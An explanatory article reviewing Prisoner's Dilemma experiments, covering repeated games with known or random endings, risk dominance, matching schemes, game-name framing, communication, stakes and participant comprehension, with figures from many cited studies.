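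The Zürich experiment allows a rough check with real people. Forty-five of the 96 students (47 percent) defected after both possible first moves, behaving as if they preferred T to R and P to S, as a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. If the experimenters had paired students at random, about 22 percent of pairs would have consisted of two such students. In the other 78 percent, at least one person would have been playing a different game by Binmore's own test. The estimate assumes that the students cared only about the final amounts of money. Some may have been rewarding or punishing the first mover, but in a simultaneous game they would have had no earlier move to respond to.

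## What changes when the same game is played more than once?

When two people play more than one round, they can respond to each other's earlier moves and worry about later ones. Someone who cares only about money may then have a good reason to cooperate, so cooperation is weaker evidence of kindness than in a one-shot game. The strength of that reason depends partly on how the game ends.

### A known last round

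Suppose Anna and Ben play ten rounds with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, and both know that the tenth round is the last. By backward induction, two selfish players will defect in every round and earn $10 each, instead of the $30 each they would earn by always cooperating. In the ninth round, Anna expects to get $1 in the tenth whatever she does now, so she can add $1 to all four payoffs, which become $6, $4, $2 and $1. The differences between the payoffs stay the same, so defecting still dominates. In the eighth round she adds $2, and the same reasoning applies in every earlier round.

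Every step assumes that the later rounds will go the same way whatever Anna does now. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), by David Kreps and colleagues, showed that a little doubt about the other player can break the argument. Suppose that in a two-round game some people are conditional cooperators, who will cooperate in the second round if their partner cooperated in the first, and everyone else cooperates in the first round to pass for one of them. If Anna also cooperates in the first round, she gives up $2. She can then defect in the second round and get $5 instead of $1 if Ben is a conditional cooperator. Cooperating first is worth it if she thinks there is at least a one-half chance that he is.

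In a longer game, cooperation is worth trying even with a much smaller chance that the other player will reciprocate. Suppose Anna and Ben play ten rounds, and each either always defects or follows the grim strategy that Nash described, which never cooperates again after a defection. Grim earns Anna $30 if Ben also plays grim and $9 if he always defects. Always defecting earns her $14 if Ben plays grim and $10 if he always defects. Grim earns her more on average if there is more than a 6 percent chance that Ben is playing it.

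On this theory, selfish players imitate cooperators early on and defect as the end approaches. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it by controlling whether participants could build a reputation and manipulating their beliefs about whether an opponent might be irrational or altruistic. Participants responded much as the theory predicts, but Andreoni and Miller also concluded that people bring some "homemade altruism" into the laboratory.

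*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared one-shot and repeated games among students at the University of Iowa. The payoffs were 1000, 800, 350 and 0 points, and more points gave a player a better chance of winning a $1 prize. Forty students played 20 one-shot games, each against a different person. Another 30 played ten one-shot games for experience and then two ten-round games with different partners. Students cooperated 22 percent of the time in the last ten one-shot games, compared with 52 percent in the first ten-round game and 57 percent in the second.

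Cooperation in the ten-round games declined, but much later than the theory predicts. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, it should have fallen below 10 percent by the fifth round, but it stayed above 50 percent through the ninth. Only 3 of the 30 pairs played consistently with the theory throughout. Requiring two people to match an exact equilibrium for ten rounds is a strict test, though, and concern for reputation could still help explain why cooperation more than doubled when students kept the same partner. Altruism alone doesn't explain the increase well, because Cooper and colleagues estimated that only about one student in eight was an altruist.

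In the tenth round, when students had nothing left to gain from a good reputation, they cooperated 14 times out of 60 (23 percent), almost exactly the one-shot rate.

### A random ending

Backward induction has nowhere to start if any round might be followed by another. Write δ for the continuation probability, and suppose that Anna and Ben both play grim. If Anna defects, she gains T − R now and loses R − P in every later round, because Ben will never cooperate again. After any given round, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ). She therefore has no reason to defect if

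(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Anna gains $2 by defecting and loses $2 in each later round. She needs to expect at least one more round, so the threshold is 0.5. The calculation is the same in every round because the expected number of remaining rounds never falls. Ben's threat is also credible because once both players are due to defect forever, neither can gain by cooperating.

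In Dresher's asymmetric matrix, the threshold is 0.5 for Alchian and 0.67 for Williams. If their game had ended at random, with a 0.6 probability of continuing after each round, Alchian would have had an incentive to cooperate but could not have counted on Williams to do the same. Williams would have expected 2.5 pennies from steady cooperation and 2.75 from defecting at once.

Above the threshold, selfish players can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but they can also defect forever, since nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. Many other patterns of play are also possible in equilibrium if δ is high enough, a result known as the folk theorem.

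### Why the sucker's payoff matters again

S doesn't appear in the threshold, because a player who is sure that the other will play grim never expects to cooperate alone. Real players are rarely sure of this. The table shows what Anna can expect to earn from a whole game if δ is 0.75.

| Anna's expected total | Ben plays grim | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna plays grim** | $12 | $3 |
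| **Anna always defects** | $8 | $4 |

If grim and always defecting are the only two strategies, Anna wants to do the same as Ben. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which her best choice depends on what she expects him to do. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy in such a game risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to pick either one. If Anna thinks this about Ben, she can expect to earn an average of $7.50 with grim and $6 by always defecting, so grim, the cooperative strategy, is risk dominant.

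In general, this requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is 0.6. The right-hand side is the sum of the greed and fear indices, or 1 − K. The index that Rapoport proposed in 1967 therefore has an exact meaning in repeated games, because a higher K lowers the continuation probability at which cooperation becomes risk dominant. The same calculation gives 0.75 for Alchian and 0.83 for Williams.

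An experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, included in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, shows why S matters. In one treatment, δ was 0.75, the normalised gain g was 1 and the normalised loss l was 8. These payoffs are equivalent to Anna and Ben's game with the sucker's payoff lowered from zero to minus $15. The equilibrium threshold is still 0.5, so steady cooperation is an equilibrium, but the risk-dominance threshold rises to 0.9, which is above δ. Cooperation was very low.

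This can be reconciled with the finding by Gächter and colleagues that a worse S hardly affects one-shot play, because the players are in different situations. In a one-shot game, someone who fears defection usually wants to defect anyway. In a long repeated game, even a selfish person may want to start by cooperating, and whether she does can depend on how much she is likely to lose if the other player defects at the start.

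Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a finer measure, the smallest chance of the other player playing grim that would make grim worthwhile. In Anna's table it is 20 percent. It would be 50 percent at δ = 0.6 and 6 percent at δ = 0.9. They call this measure the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because it is the range of beliefs that would lead a player to defect.

### What people do when the ending is random

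Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan's 1978 experiment found only a modest effect. As the continuation probability rose from 0.105 to 0.5 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 30 to 36 percent. In their second experiment, in 1983, it rose from 18 to 37 percent and then fell to 29. But Dal Bó points out that the participants played against the experimenter, who followed a set strategy, and that their pay was not proportional to their points. They also played only one repeated game under each set of rules, which turned out to matter a lot.

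Dal Bó tested whether people respond to the prospect of a future or simply cooperate more in longer games. In half of his sessions, the die described earlier determined the length of each game. In the other half, players knew that each game would last one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the die games. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, excluding the first three matches (a match is one complete game with one partner).

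| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10 | | | |
| Two rounds, known | 13 | 7 | | |
| Random, two on average | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Four rounds, known | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random, four on average | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

Students in the second and third rows could expect to play the same number of rounds, but those with a random ending cooperated more than twice as often in the first round. The first-round difference was smaller in the longer games, where cooperation was 46 percent with a random ending and 35 percent without. By the fourth round, it had grown to 35 percent against 11. To check whether students might have overestimated how long the die would keep them playing, Dal Bó separately asked people for estimates, and 93 percent gave one that was correct or too low.

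He also tested the equilibrium threshold directly. Besides the earlier matrix, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, he used one in which R was 75 and P was 45. K is one third in both, but the threshold is 0.54 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so a continuation probability of 0.5 falls between them. At that probability, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first matrix and 19 percent under the second. In one-shot games, mutual cooperation was slightly less common under the second matrix than the first, so the difference wasn't simply due to its players being more cooperative people.

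Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave 266 undergraduates at New York University much more practice. Each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for every game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 throughout. The last two columns show the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a repeated game.

| R | δ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | First match | All matches |
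|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 54 | 19 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57 | 39 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34 | 26 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 37 | 61 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57 | 85 |

When R was 40, people who expected shorter games cooperated more often in the first match, at 54 percent compared with 37 percent for those who expected longer games. Over all matches, those with longer games cooperated about three times as often, so the first match alone would have been misleading.

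The groups' cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. When cooperation was not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in games starting in the first ten rounds of the session to 6 percent after 110 rounds. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 percent. When cooperation was both, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent, but three of the nine sessions in that group ended with less cooperation than they began with. Risk dominance is a better guide than the equilibrium threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that people will learn to cooperate.

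The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools 2,415 participants from 15 papers and finds the same pattern. By the seventh match, people cooperated in the first round 56 percent of the time when cooperation was risk dominant and 16 percent when it wasn't. Papers with at least one of the two as an author supplied 73 percent of the participants, though the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

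The survey also suggests that Roth and Murnighan found a small effect because the effect grows as subjects play more matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to predict how much cooperation would rise if the continuation probability increased from 0.105 to 0.895 with the 1978 payoffs. They estimated a rise of about 13 percentage points in the first match, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan observed. The predicted rise is 39 points by the seventh match and 61 by the fifteenth.

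To isolate uncertainty about other players, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, put people in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. They kept the payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection, a lone defector and a lone cooperator the same across group sizes, so the equilibrium threshold didn't change. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it partly by elimination, and people may also feel less responsible for the outcome in a large group. Participants could switch moves at any moment during a game, so the cooperation rates aren't comparable with those from games played in rounds.

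### Does cooperation unravel with practice?

If people learn to play as backward induction predicts, cooperation in games of known length should start to collapse earlier as they gain experience. Early results conflicted. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that, with practice, the breakdown moved to earlier rounds, while Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later.

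In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with up to 30 matches per person. Its games lasted four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. In the eight-round games with the easy payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent. Last-round cooperation fell towards zero, and the decline then spread slowly to the preceding rounds.

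Their explanation is that people were learning to use a threshold strategy and to set the threshold earlier. This strategy cooperates with a cooperator until a chosen round, the threshold, and defects from then on. If Ben plans to start defecting in round eight, Anna should start in round seven, and if he works this out, he should start in round six.

The first kind of learning can hide the second. Suppose Anna plans to cooperate for four rounds and defect from the fifth, but at first she often defects too soon by mistake. As she gets better at following her plan, her average first defection comes later, although her plan hasn't changed. Embrey and colleagues therefore also looked at the last round in which people cooperated. It came earlier with experience in every version of their game, as backward induction suggests, even where the first defection came later.

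The process is so slow that first-round cooperation in the long, easy game hadn't begun to fall after 30 matches. Simulations based on each participant's learning suggest that some cooperation could survive far more practice than any laboratory session allows.

People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because length makes successful cooperation worth more. Many researchers had assumed the reason was that people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing the difficult eight-round game with the easy four-round game. In both, a player choosing between grim and always defecting would need to see about a 41 percent chance that the other was playing grim to prefer grim. The eight-round game requires twice as many steps of reasoning, but first-round cooperation was much the same in both, mostly between 40 and 60 percent.

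People also seem to understand the difference between games with a known end and games without one. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partner to do. The participants' answers were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game.

### Partners, strangers and people who have played before

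Experimenters call it partner matching when the same two people stay together and stranger matching when the pairs change every round. Dal Bó reports that in an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, where each round had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, people cooperated 55 percent of the time under partner matching and 6 percent under stranger matching. Cooperation rose with experience only among the fixed pairs.

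In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) compared fixed and changing partners over 100 rounds with 188 people in Brussels. Those with fixed partners mostly settled into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, whereas mutual defection was the most common outcome among those whose partners changed. Participants with fixed partners earned €10.61 on average, and the others earned €7.85. Participants didn't know exactly when the game would end, so the probability they assigned to another round is unknown.

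Stranger matching doesn't always produce a series of separate games. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey includes a session by Andreoni and Miller in which 14 people played 200 one-shot games. Each person had only 13 possible partners, so met each one about 15 times on average. In a small group, a defection can also affect the person who started it indirectly. If Anna exploits Ben and he responds by defecting against his next partner, the defections may eventually spread to someone who is about to play Anna. Cooper and colleagues arranged the pairs to rule out such indirect effects, as Dal Bó later did.

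Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found no difference in first-round cooperation between experiments that paired people at random, experiments that never paired the same two people twice, and experiments that also ruled out indirect effects.

People can still learn under any of these arrangements, as long as they see the results. Cooperation in Cooper and colleagues' one-shot games averaged 38 percent over the first ten games and 22 percent over the last ten, although nobody met the same partner twice. In the survey's pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a match by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a 15-round match than after a five-round match, although match length was random.

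Such effects can build up. If a group starts out near the point where cooperating and defecting look equally good, chance outcomes in a few early matches could lead most people to cooperate or most to defect. Twenty people who keep playing each other therefore don't provide 20 independent measurements. When Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether the differences in their 2011 experiment could be due to chance, they allowed for choices within a session being related.

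Researchers sometimes discard early rounds to remove the effects of learning. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly record people learning the game. That threshold is unlikely to apply to every experiment, since participants in Embrey and colleagues' experiment were still changing their behaviour after more than 100 rounds. Discarding early choices also removes the best evidence of what people were inclined to do when they arrived.

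### Which rate to report

In Dal Bó's four-round games with a known end, students cooperated 35 percent of the time in the first round, 11 percent in the last and 21 percent overall. The cooperation rate for the same games therefore depends on which rounds are counted.

The first-round rate measures how many people are willing to open with cooperation, whether out of kindness or because they expect to gain from it in later rounds. The last-round rate mostly excludes the second motive when players know the round is the last. In both Dal Bó's and Cooper and colleagues' experiments, it was within about a percentage point of the one-shot rate. However, players reach the last round with a history, so someone who defects there may be retaliating for earlier defections. The average over all rounds measures how well pairs sustained cooperation.

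A researcher who wants to know how people treat a stranger they will never meet again should have subjects play once, or several times without seeing any results, as the Nottingham students did. A researcher who wants to know what people do once they understand the game needs many matches with feedback, and should report how the cooperation rate changed as well as where it ended. Stranger matching with feedback suits the second purpose but not the first, even though many papers describe these games as one-shot. Testing whether the prospect of future dealings makes people cooperate requires a stated continuation probability and a comparison group that plays games of the same expected length with a known ending, as in Dal Bó's design.

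Repeated games are a poor way to measure altruism. In a 2014 study by Dreber and colleagues, which Dal Bó and Fréchette review, people who gave more money to a passive stranger also cooperated more in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Where it was an equilibrium, generosity did not predict cooperation, and most participants said they mainly aimed to earn the most points in the long run.

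In another study that the survey covers, Reuben and Suetens (2012) let participants choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Participants cooperated less in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they knew that their partner was doing so. That share is much lower than the 47 percent of Zürich students who returned a first mover's cooperation in a one-shot game, though the payoffs and the participants' experience also differed.

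In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, people played repeated games against robots. Differences in cognitive ability predicted how close they came to the best possible play, while other personal differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperating. Concern for the partner can hardly explain this bias, since the partner was a robot.

Repeated games are better suited to some questions. Dal Bó argues that people's dealings with each other very rarely have a definite last stage that everyone involved knows. For a researcher studying how colleagues or trading partners keep an arrangement going, the threat of retaliation is part of the subject, and a one-shot game would remove it.

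Repetition also shows how people reciprocate. A one-shot game can show whether Anna returns a favour, but not whether she forgives Ben for defecting or how long that takes. To study this, researchers estimate which strategies best fit each sequence of choices, or ask participants to specify a complete plan in advance. Dal Bó and Fréchette find in their survey that three simple strategies account for most behaviour: always defecting, grim, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A cooperation rate of 100 percent would not distinguish grim from tit-for-tat, because both cooperate until the partner defects. After a defection, a tit-for-tat player resumes cooperating once the partner does, while a grim player defects for the rest of the game.

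## How do instructions, labels, stakes and understanding affect the result?

Two laboratories can use the same matrix and number of rounds and still report very different cooperation rates, because participants also respond to the instructions, the name of the game, the size of the payments and what they believe about the other player. If one of these features shifts everyone's rate by the same amount, researchers can still compare groups who played under identical conditions. But if it affects some people more than others, it can make two equally cooperative groups look different, even within a single experiment.

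### Telling people what to want

In *Trust and suspicion*, the psychologist Morton Deutsch (1958) gave participants cooperative, individualistic or competitive instructions. He told the cooperative group to think of themselves as partners and to care about the other player's welfare as well as their own. He told the individualistic group that their only motivation should be to win as much money as possible for themselves. The cooperative group cooperated more.

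An experimenter who gives Anna the cooperative instructions is asking her to set a to 1 in the altruism formula used earlier, and so to value Ben's money as much as her own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she would then cooperate whatever she expected him to do. An experimenter who gives her the individualistic instructions is asking her to set a to 0 and defect. The cooperation rate in such an experiment therefore depends partly on how willing people are to obey the experimenter, and a more obedient group will show a bigger gap between the conditions.

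### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

The game's name can affect cooperation even when the rest of the instructions are neutral. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which they called the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Liberman and her colleagues also found more cooperation under the community name among 40 Israeli pilot trainees, who played either the Kommuna Game or the Bursa Game.

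These samples were small, and even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate early in a seven-round game. Johanna Mollerstrom, Tore Ellingsen and two colleagues avoided both problems in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?* (2012). They recruited first-year economics students at two universities in Stockholm, and 228 of them played an ordinary one-shot game. The payoffs were 80, 50, 20 and 5 Swedish kronor, with a dollar worth about 7.5 kronor. This is Anna and Ben's game with each dollar replaced by 15 kronor and 5 kronor added to every payoff. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

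| | Stock Market Game | Community Game |
|---|---|---|
| Södertörn University College | 33 | 53 |
| Stockholm School of Economics | 21 | 35 |
| Both | 26 | 45 |

The Södertörn students cooperated more than the School of Economics students under either name. But a researcher who used the community name at the School of Economics and the stock market name at Södertörn would have recorded cooperation rates of 35 and 33 percent, and might have concluded that the two groups were equally cooperative.

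Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. In the 2023 review, a two-player experiment with 204 people found cooperation 10.7 points higher in a Community Game than in a Stock Exchange Game. Another, with 52 people, found cooperation 8.9 points lower in a Community Game than in a Banker Game. The two smallest two-player experiments, with 48 and 52 people, produced the most extreme results in each direction, as expected if chance accounts for much of the spread.

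It is also unclear whether "community" raises cooperation or "Wall Street" lowers it. Some of the reviewed experiments included a neutral version, without a suggestive name, but none found a statistically significant difference between it and the named versions. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment, again with a neutral version, in which 188 people played a public goods game, a group dilemma where each person decides how much to pay into a shared fund. People contributed more under the community name than under the Wall Street name when they played ten rounds, but the name made no clear difference when they played once.

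### Does a name change what people want or what they expect?

The word "community" might make Anna want to cooperate. Or she may already be willing to cooperate with a cooperator, and the word may make her more confident that Ben is one. The inequality-averse Anna described earlier cooperates only if she is at least 80 percent sure that Ben will, so a small rise in confidence could change her choice.

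Mollerstrom and her colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the game. In one version, a computer chose the partner's move, cooperating as often as real players had under the same name. A real student received the partner's earnings but knew nothing about the game. The name then made almost no difference. Of the deciding students, 27 percent cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 29 percent in the Community Game. In a follow-up with 137 deciding students, the recipients learned about the game and the decider's choice, but the name still had no significant effect. A wish to look generous in a community setting therefore doesn't seem to explain the original result.

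In the other version, 272 students played in sequence. A second mover already knows the first mover's choice, so a name should affect her if it makes her want to cooperate, but not if it only changes expectations. Second movers returned cooperation about equally often under both names, and the researchers concluded that names work mainly through expectations.

The sequential experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the simultaneous game, where the name made a difference of 14 points among students at the School of Economics. All 272 students in the sequential game attended the same school, but only half were second movers, or about 68 for each name, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. They also played in 2009, and Mollerstrom and her colleagues acknowledge that the financial crisis may have changed how people reacted to a game named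 after the stock market.

The computer result also needs explaining, because if students expected more cooperation in the Community Game, they should have expected more from a computer that copied real players. The researchers suggest that people are generous towards a partner who is willing to cooperate, and a computer's move doesn't show whether the person receiving the money is willing.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that, contrary to the usual effect, people playing a repeated sequential dilemma contributed more under the Wall Street name than under the community name. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players believed about each other, which further supports the role of expectations.

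If a name works through expectations, its effect will depend on what it means to participants. Mollerstrom and her colleagues mention an experiment in which the community name failed to raise contributions, apparently because participants thought badly of their community. In a meta-analysis of trust experiments, Balliet and Van Lange found that countries differ in how closely people's cooperation follows their trust in others. A name that raised trust equally everywhere could therefore raise cooperation more in some countries than in others.

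The game's name can also create a difference in cooperation between men and women. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013), in *Gender differences in social framing effects*, found that women in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma were highly sensitive to the name and men were not. *Prosocial behavior and gender* reports a similar pattern across several games. Men and women generally behaved alike under neutral conditions, but social framing tended to make women more generous or cooperative without affecting men. A researcher who used a communal name might therefore report that women are more cooperative, while one who used neutral wording would find no difference.

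### Stories and rearranged payoffs

Some experimenters replace the matrix with a realistic story. Colman's *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games* (1979) reviews a 1970 experiment by Orwant and Orwant in which 165 journalism students made choices in either ten matrices or ten stories. In one story, reporters from rival newspapers have ten minutes to file a report on a warehouse fire and only one telephone. Each can let the other call first or insist on going first. The students cooperated more in the stories, but a scoop or a missed story has no set value in points, so the two versions may not have had the same payoffs.

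Colman tried to keep the payoffs equivalent and found the opposite effect. He had 80 people play in pairs, using either a realistic story or one of three abstract versions, and those with the story cooperated least. Together, the experiments suggest that a story's effect depends on its content. It may also depend on the participants, since journalism students probably have firmer expectations than most people of what a rival reporter would do with the only phone.

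Even presenting the same payoffs differently can affect the result. Suppose T, R, P and S are 18, 12, 6 and 0. Instead of showing a matrix, the experimenter can tell players how much each move gives them and how much it gives the other person. A player's earnings are what she gives herself plus what the other player gives her. The table shows two ways to do this.

| | First version: self, other | Second version: self, other |
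|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 0, 12 |
| Defect | 12, −6 | 6, 0 |

In the second version, two cooperators each give themselves nothing and receive 12. A lone defector keeps 6 and receives 12, for a total of 18. The first version produces the same totals, as does the matrix. (The method works only when T + S equals R + P, so Anna and Ben's game can't be split up this way.)

Colman reports that people cooperated unusually often in versions of the game where a player's largest gain comes from the other's cooperation. Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel suggested that this presentation emphasises how much each player depends on the other. Whatever the reason, two studies with identical payoffs are not strictly comparable if one showed people a matrix and the other asked them whether to keep 6 or give away 12.

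### Talking before choosing

Discussion between players is one of the most reliable ways to raise cooperation. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis, which pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 on the Prisoner's Dilemma and related dilemmas, found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large effect, which was stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages.

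Talk doesn't alter the payoffs, and in a one-shot game Anna can promise to cooperate and then defect. If Ben is selfish, her promise gives him no reason to cooperate even if he believes it, but it could persuade him if he wants to cooperate and fears being the only one. Colman describes a 1964 experiment by Gary Evans in which cooperation was highest when players could make promises with stiff penalties for breaking them, lower when promises had no penalties, and lowest without promises. The penalties also change the game, since a large enough fine for defecting removes the temptation to do so.

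The way people communicate also matters. Harvey Wichman (1970) had pairs play 70 rounds in which they could see and hear each other, only hear each other, only see each other, or do neither. Cooperation fell in that order, so hearing a partner helped more than seeing one. Only pairs who could both see and hear each other kept cooperation high and stable.

Conversation doesn't help everyone equally. Deutsch found that it made little difference to people given cooperative or competitive instructions, who already knew from their goals what to do, and mattered mainly to those given individualistic ones. Kenneth Terhune observed in 1968 that players may also ignore the chance to talk, use it ineptly, or use it to deceive. An experiment that allows talk therefore partly measures how well people negotiate. If one group consists of friends who share a first language and another of strangers who don't,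 a difference in their cooperation rates may reflect how easily they can talk.

Experimenters can also allow communication by accident. In a 1962 experiment, Rapoport, Chammah and two colleagues gave players a break of one to two hours after several hundred rounds. Cooperation rose significantly after the break, and the researchers suspected that the players had used it to agree on a strategy.

### Pennies, course credit and imaginary money

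Economists usually insist on paying participants according to their choices. Roth traces the practice partly to 1942, when Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman criticized an experiment in which someone made many imaginary choices between bundles of hats, coats and shoes. They called such answers "valueless" because people cannot know how they would react in a real situation. But real payments may be too small to matter, and around 1960 Scodel and his colleagues suspected that theirs were. Philip Gallo and Charles McClintock argued in 1965 that people playing for trivial sums may relieve the boredom by trying to beat the other player.

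Theory doesn't settle whether larger stakes should reduce cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves K, g and l unchanged. If Anna values each of Ben's dollars at half of one of her own, her decision also stays the same, because the cost to her and the benefit to him both rise tenfold. But suppose she would pay $3 to avoid the guilt of betraying a cooperator, whatever the stakes. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, betrayal gains her $2, so she would cooperate with a known cooperator. With payoffs ten times as large, it gains her $20, so she would defect.

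Early experiments comparing real and imaginary rewards gave conflicting results. According to Colman, Evans found that students playing for course credit cooperated about as much as those playing for imaginary money. Lawrence Wrightsman ran two experiments in 1966 with substantial real rewards and also found no significant effect. In 1968, Radlow, Weidner and Hurst found more cooperation with real money, but the difference was significant only among people given competitive instructions. Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein found less cooperation with real money in 1969. Gallo and Sheposh corrected what they saw as flaws in the design of that experiment, repeated it twice, and found more cooperation with real money.

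Colman concludes only that incentives may influence choices. The conflicting results make it hard to defend any fixed correction for studies without payment. The evidence on the size of real payments is somewhat more consistent. Gumpert and colleagues varied the sums from very small to very large and found no significant effect on cooperation. *A Public Dilemma* reports that television contestants still cooperate about 40 percent of the time for large prizes. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examined a show with widely varying stakes and found surprisingly high cooperation for sums that would normally seem large but looked tiny in the context of the show. However, a television studio differs from a laboratory in much more than the prize.

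Equal payments can also affect groups differently. If guilt works like Anna's $3, people who find $2 trivial will give it up more readily than people who need it. A richer group might then cooperate more in the same game without caring more about others. Researchers face the same problem when they match stakes across currencies.

### Did the participants understand the game?

People who cooperate in a one-shot game may have misunderstood it. Charlan Nemeth argued in 1972 that seemingly irrational behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments arises mostly because the situation is hard to understand. Colman notes that in Rapoport and Chammah's long games, slightly more than half of the first choices were cooperative, and the rate then fell rapidly. People may have arrived with goodwill and lost it, but the first choices would also be near 50 percent cooperative if most people chose at random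 until they understood the payoffs.

Confusion about the game can create a false difference between groups. Suppose that people in two groups cooperate 20 percent of the time when they understand the game, and choose at random, cooperating 50 percent of the time, when they don't. If 10 percent of the first group are confused, its cooperation rate will be 23 percent. If 40 percent of the second group are confused, its rate will be 32 percent. The second group will look more cooperative by 9 points, although the two groups have the same attitudes. If people who understood the game cooperated 80 percent of the time, the same confusion would make the second group look less cooperative.

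The share of people who misread the matrix depends on the instructions and the participants, so no single figure applies to all experiments. Inconsistent choices give a rough indication. In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the students were inconsistent at least once for any given index, though some may have understood the payoffs and been close to indifferent. Cooperation with a known defector may also be a sign of error, but an altruist might do it on purpose.

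Comprehension questions can reduce confusion, but only if the experimenter chooses carefully what to ask and how to handle wrong answers. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what each player would earn, which someone can answer correctly without a view on which move is better. *Testing Behaviors in the Play of an Expected Prisoner's Dilemma* (Arend, 2023) used much stricter screening. Workers on Mechanical Turk had to identify a dominant strategy in another game and calculate the expected value of a bet before they could take part. Of the 200 who took part, 77 percent defected in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, 18 percent cooperated and the rest chose a mixture.

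The Mechanical Turk workers in Gächter and colleagues' one-game experiment defected much less often, cooperating between 47 and 64 percent of the time. Better understanding can't be credited with the whole difference, because Arend's screening favoured people who already knew some game theory, and asking them to find a dominant strategy may have suggested that this was the right way to play. Arend's participants also faced a hypothetical rival, so cooperating couldn't benefit anyone. Even in this screened group, 27 percent did not give a specific reason that fitted their choice.

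Excluding people who fail the questions can therefore replace one bias with another. If a test excludes 5 percent of students and 40 percent of a sample of the general public, the researcher compares nearly all of the students with only the members of the public who are best at reading payoff tables. Explaining the game again until everyone passes avoids this, but it can make people think harder about the payoffs than they otherwise would. That may not affect everyone equally, since *Prosocial behavior and gender* reports that encouraging reflection made men less generous or cooperative but didn't affect women. If exclusions are unavoidable, reporting the cooperation rate with and without the people who failed shows readers how much the exclusions change it.

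### Partners who don't exist

Many psychologists have had participants play against a fixed sequence of moves, sometimes letting them believe that the partner was another participant. This gives every participant the same partner, whereas in free play one person's early defection can change everything the partner does afterwards. S. S. Komorita and Jerome Mechling used this method in 1967 to study forgiveness. They encouraged people to cooperate, led them to believe that the partner had betrayed them, and counted the rounds until they cooperated again. People took longer when T was high or S was low.

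However, the resulting cooperation rates measure how people respond to a particular program. Colman's review found that people cooperated more with a partner who always cooperated than with one who always defected. In several experiments, they also cooperated more with a tit-for-tat program than people do with each other. What researchers called a "reformed sinner", a partner who defected at first, then always cooperated and finally switched to tit-for-tat, produced cooperation that lasted for many rounds. Cooperation did not last when the partner started by always cooperating and then switched to tit-for-tat.

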